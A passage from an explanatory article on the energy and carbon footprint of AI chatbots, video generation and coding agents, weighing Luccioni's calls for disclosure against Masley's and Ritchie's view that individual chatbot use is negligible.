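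Epoch AI explains the same number differently, saying that de Vries relied on a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query. De Vries may have used both methods. Either way, the figure had a weak basis, and according to Epoch AI the biggest problem was the assumed length of the answers.

Luccioni and colleagues found that 53 of 100 news articles repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search. Another 22 gave other precise numbers, which the researchers think probably came from the same source. Only five called for caution or more transparency.

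The paper also criticises a figure often used in AI's favour, the claim by companies and consultants that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which gave no detailed calculation and referred to the firm's experience with its clients.

They measured how little users can know by examining traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Among its 20 most used models in May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models whose makers had published neither environmental data nor enough detail for an outside estimate. Another 14% went through models that outsiders could assess indirectly. Only 2% went through a model with published environmental data, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so these shares may differ for the general public, who mainly use the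 companies' own apps.

Luccioni and colleagues want developers to publish measurements along with the hardware, location and method behind them. They want customers to ask for this information in contracts and governments to require it. Companies often say competition prevents disclosure, but the researchers reply that food companies compete while printing ingredients on their labels.

Two companies published more detailed figures soon afterwards. In July 2025 Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a typical 400-token answer. Google's paper followed in August. In it, Elsworth and colleagues write that companies' own data are missing at the time people need them most, citing *Misinformation by Omission*.

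Google gives a clear measurement boundary and method, as Luccioni and colleagues asked for in their paper, but it calculates emissions after subtracting the clean energy it has bought. The researchers had asked for emissions based on the local grid, because they think such purchases let companies under-report. Google reports that its electricity caused 94 grams of emissions per kWh in 2024 if these purchases are counted and 345 grams if they are not. At the higher figure, the electricity for a median prompt would account for about 0.08 grams instead of 0.02.

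Outsiders still have to estimate how closed models compare. Luccioni's firm does this in its 2026 dashboard, more than a year after she urged people to stop reverse-engineering numbers from hearsay.

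## Is one person's chatbot use negligible?

Typing questions into a chatbot adds very little to one person's energy use. Even at the old estimate of 3 Wh per query, 20 queries a day come to about 0.2% of an average US household's electricity. Luccioni has largely accepted this, and most of her replies concern total energy use and the choices of companies and governments. But someone who runs coding agents all day can use hundreds of times as much energy as someone who only chats.

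### Masley's argument

Masley started writing on the subject after people at parties told him that ChatGPT was terrible for the planet. He set out his case in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* and condensed it in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*. It has four steps:

1. A text query uses at most about 3 Wh, and probably about 0.3 Wh.
2. That is a tiny share of the energy a person uses in a day.
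3. People who care about the climate have limited time and attention, and should spend them on things that cause substantial emissions.
4. So nobody should feel guilty about using a chatbot, or shame others for it.

Masley first assumed that a chatbot query uses 3 Wh, then switched to 0.3 Wh when newer estimates came out. He puts an average American's energy use at about 30 kWh a day, so 20 queries a day would add 0.02% at 0.3 Wh each, or 0.2% at 3 Wh. Even at 13.4 Wh, the upper limit he calculated from the number of chips Microsoft and OpenAI own, they would add about 0.9%, or about 2% if the rest of the data centre's power is included.

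The 30 kWh seems to be a household's electricity use, not one person's total energy use. Masley quotes MIT Technology Review as equating 109 GWh with a year's electricity for 10,400 US homes, which is 29 kWh per home per day. Dividing that between two or three people would double or triple the percentages, but adding the fuel for their cars, heating and flights would lower them again.

The answer is similar for carbon emissions. In a later "cheat sheet" version of his post, Masley estimates that each query emits 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide, including a share for training the model and making the chips. By his figures, this is 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, so 20 queries a day would add about 0.013%. Skipping one flight to Europe would prevent as much carbon dioxide as 10 million queries emit.

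He also argues that chatting takes time away from activities that use more energy, such as driving. Reading 1,000 answers of 100 words each would take six and a half hours, so reading speed limits how much energy a person can use by chatting.

Masley's point about limited attention is harder to check. He compares worrying about chatbots to urging people to hang up their laundry when they could be switching to green heating. The comparison doesn't show that avoiding ChatGPT makes people less likely to switch their heating, and some may do both. But his conclusion hardly depends on this point, because a change of 0.02% is too small to feel guilty about either way.

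Ritchie came to the same view in May 2025, after Masley's cheat sheet prompted her to go through the numbers herself. "I have stopped worrying about it and I think you should too," she wrote. Willison, who quotes this passage, considers her more credible on the subject than Masley or himself. She too relies on published estimates, so her support is a second check of the reasoning, not a new measurement. In *How much electricity does AI consume?* she puts a typical text query at around 0.3 Wh and adds that technology companies should be more open about their energy use.

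### What Masley leaves out

Masley limits his claim to chatbots and image generators, excluding video, and he does not defend AI's total energy use. In *A pause (for now) on AI and the environment posts*, he is glad that more people now hold the view he considers correct. On that view, individual prompts have almost no environmental impact, but AI as a whole will strain the grid and affect local electricity prices and air pollution. He also wants much stricter regulation of AI companies.

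National averages are a poor measure of these local effects. Data centres use about 5% of US electricity but more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. A Virginian who gave up chatbots would barely reduce demand on the local grid, since the data centres there serve users everywhere.

### Luccioni's replies

Luccioni addressed individual use most clearly in a May 2026 interview with WIRED. Asked how she handles conversations about AI and the environment that lack nuance, she said that "maybe each individual query is not a big deal", but that it then has to be multiplied by the number of users. She added that people should have the figures "even if the numbers are tiny", because they already have similar figures for transport and food.

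"It's not about not using AI," Luccioni said. "I think we're past that." She wants companies to choose suitable models and pay a little more for data centres that run on renewable energy. She also wants ChatGPT and Claude to show users how much energy each query or conversation used. For most people, such a meter would probably confirm Masley's point.

Luccioni has been more critical of personal habits elsewhere. In the Masters of Scale podcast episode *The hidden environmental costs of a single AI prompt*, she described a "disconnect" in people who say they care about climate change and try not to fly. She seems to mean that they don't apply the same care to AI. But if one flight to Europe equals 10 million queries, they are right to worry about the flight first.

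Luccioni and Masley do not appear to have debated directly. The closest they came was in 2025, when Luccioni told MIT Technology Review that the few available numbers "may shed a tiny sliver of light" on the present, but that "all bets are off" for the coming years. Masley wrote that he completely agreed, except that he thought the numbers shed more than a sliver of light. Luccioni does not seem to have replied.

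Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford answer a broader version of the objection in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). This version, which they attribute to a 2024 text by Castro and not to Masley, is that AI's energy use deserves no more concern than the energy people use to watch television or microwave popcorn. They reply that AI already causes significant environmental harm and that governments can, and probably should, treat some uses as more necessary than others. With a limited energy budget, for example, a government might favour AI that helps sustainable development over AI that writes personalised advertisements. They also expect AI to change the economy and society much more than other uses of energy do.

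Those are reasons for governments to pay attention to AI. They do not show that anyone should ask a chatbot fewer questions.

### Does it help to multiply by the number of users?

Masley answers the multiplication argument, though not in reply to Luccioni. In his summary, he accepts that small emissions add up in absolute terms but points out that they don't become a larger share of the whole. If everyone in a country adds 0.02% to their energy use, the country's energy use rises by 0.02%.

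He then overstates the case by supposing that chatbots make up 1/100,000 of a person's emissions. His own figure of 1/150,000 is for a single query, so 20 queries a day would make up about 1/7,500. His reasoning still holds with the larger share.

A billion queries a day at 0.3 Wh each use about 110 GWh a year, enough for roughly 10,000 US homes. This is about 0.02% of the 565 TWh that Bahi cites as the projected use of all data centres in 2026. Even if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, or under 1% of what data centres use today, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

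The total still matters to anyone who can change it. If OpenAI made those billion daily answers 10% more efficient, it would save about 11 GWh a year, while a user who gave up 20 queries a day would save about 2 kWh a year.

Readers who commented on Ritchie's article about ChatGPT's footprint raised a version of the multiplication argument that doesn't depend on the energy of each query. One wrote that using AI shows companies there is demand, which encourages them to build more. That is true of users as a group, but one person's influence on demand is presumably about as small as their share of the queries. Another reader quoted Ritchie's caveat that AI's total energy demand is a problem, even if it is similar to that of other sectors that need to electrify.

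One can agree with both Luccioni and her critics. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) saw little sense in discouraging ChatGPT use on environmental grounds and thought people would do better to insulate their homes. It also wrote that "we are really in the dark" about the climate impact of developing generative AI, and that holding companies to account depends on voluntary disclosure and on researchers like Luccioni.

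### Can efficiency increase total energy use?

In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that as industries used coal more efficiently, they burned more of it. Greater efficiency lowers the price of a product, so people buy more. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox when the extra demand outweighs the saving.

Luccioni and colleagues think this could happen with AI. They note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though chips and data centres were becoming more efficient. Efficiency and total use grew together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, since better models would have attracted more users anyway. Luccioni and colleagues call the effect "highly plausible" but don't claim to have proved it, and they acknowledge that similar warnings about energy use during the dot-com boom turned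 out to be wrong. The Tech Policy Press article *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* uses their paper to argue for a law requiring companies to report their impact.

In *Jevons’ Paradox*, Masley accepts that rebound effects occur but argues that they harm the climate only if total global emissions rise. He gives the example of solar panels. Suppose that making a panel emits one unit of carbon and using it saves ten. If panels become cheaper and factories make far more of them, the industry will emit more carbon, but global emissions will fall. Cheap and efficient cars, by contrast, increased total emissions because they led to much more driving.

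Masley leans towards thinking that AI will turn out like solar panels, though he says he isn't certain. He cites an IEA estimate that existing AI applications, if widely adopted, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. The agency also warned that rebound effects, such as more driving once cars drive themselves, could undercut the benefit.

The comparison with solar panels works poorly for chatbots. A panel saves emissions whenever it replaces electricity from fossil fuels, but most chatbot answers don't lead to any particular saving. One of Masley's readers objected that generative AI accounts for most of the growth in energy use, while the savings seem to come from other kinds of machine learning. Luccioni and colleagues consider the promised benefits largely hypothetical, although they cite Google data in which AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%.

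Another reader doubted that Jevons' paradox applies to AI at all, because electricity is only about 10% of the cost of AI computing and so has little effect on the price. This is a good objection when electricity is the only saving. But a model that needs less chip time per answer also reduces spending on chips, and Google attributes most of its 33-fold reduction in energy per prompt to better models.

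More efficient computing can also change what people use AI for. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

### Video, reasoning models and coding agents

Video is the only use that Masley has told people to limit. In 2025 MIT Technology Review estimated that a five-second clip from an open model took 944 Wh, about 3% of his 30 kWh. The magazine also described a day of AI use that took 2.9 kWh, and Masley calculated that three short videos made up 98% of it. He called video wasteful but said many readers doubted the number was so high.

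They may be right about typical clips. Bahi's central estimate for a short clip is 124 Wh, but it rests on only three estimates, which range from 4.3 to 944 Wh. The lowest comes from a benchmark Luccioni co-wrote. No company has published measurements for its most advanced closed video models.

Bahi estimates that one answer from a reasoning model uses 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind these figures come from a single modelling study. At 4.7 Wh each, 20 answers a day would still use only 94 Wh, or 0.3% of 30 kWh.

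Coding agents use much more energy than chatbots. An agent carries out a programming task by itself, reading files, running commands and checking the results. Each step is a new query, and each time the model has to go back over everything it has done so far.

The software developer Simon Couch estimated his own use in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026). He agrees that ordinary chatbot use is negligible, but he usually runs two or three agents at a time and thought he was probably an "extreme power user", for whom Ritchie had made an exception. He took the number of tokens from his logs, scaled up Epoch AI's estimate for very long queries, and used Anthropic's prices to guess how much energy each kind of token uses. His median session came to 41 Wh and his median day to 1,300 Wh, equivalent to 4,400 typical queries or an extra run of the dishwasher.

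These figures are rough, but they are consistent with another estimate. If Anthropic used as much energy for every dollar of its revenue, about $10 billion a year, as it did for each dollar from Couch, it would need about 85 megawatts to run its models. Josh You of Epoch AI had estimated more than 80 megawatts.

In August 2026 Zeke Hausfather, who works at the payments company Stripe, published higher figures in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an article in The Climate Brink. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 model calls. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh per day. About 96% of the tokens came from agents re-reading their earlier work. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy this re-reading takes, so his daily figure could be from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh.

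Hausfather wrote that Masley's and Ritchie's chatbot numbers are "basically right" but increasingly unrepresentative of how people use AI. Both Masley and Ritchie have since estimated high energy use for agents. According to The Climate Brink, Masley's June 2026 calculator gives about 459 Wh for one long agent session, and Ritchie's hypothetical heavy user needs 2.4 kWh a day.

The table compares one day of each kind of use with Masley's 30 kWh.

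| Use in one day | Energy | Share of 30 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 20 text queries at 0.3 Wh | 6 Wh | 0.02% |
| 20 text queries at 3 Wh | 60 Wh | 0.2% |
| 20 reasoning answers (Bahi) | 94 Wh | 0.3% |
| One short video (Bahi) | 124 Wh | 0.4% |
| One five-second video (MIT Technology Review) | 944 Wh | 3% |
| Coding agents, median day (Couch) | 1,300 Wh | 4% |
| Coding agents, average day (Hausfather) | 3,000 Wh | 10% |

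*Where Does the Energy Go?* (September 2026) reports an even higher direct measurement, about 830 Wh for the whole machine on one task from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But the test ran a single agent without batching, the same practice that engineers at Google and Microsoft object to in Luccioni's tests. The agent used about 63 times as much energy per token of output as a busy server handling 16 requests a second. Part of that gap comes from the agent's growing context and the time it spends running tools, so batching would not close it completely. The IEA's 2026 estimate is much lower, around 50 Wh of chip energy for an agent request with reasoning.

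Masley's point about reading time does not apply to agents. They can work for hours while their user does something else, and the text they wrote for Hausfather made up only about 0.4% of the tokens they processed.

Hausfather estimates that a year of his AI use would cause about 370 kilograms of emissions, roughly 2% of an average American's total and half as much as a return flight from San Francisco to New York. He sends simple tasks to smaller models, which he thinks use five to seven times less energy per token, but he doesn't recommend feeling guilty or giving up AI.

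Luccioni's argument that small individual uses add up across many people is much stronger when people use agents. By Bahi's figures, a billion people each requesting 20 short answers a day would draw about 0.3 gigawatts on average. If each also gave an agent ten tasks a day, the total would be about 63 gigawatts, nearly the average draw projected for all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and his assumption of 150 Wh per agent task comes only from Hausfather's logs.
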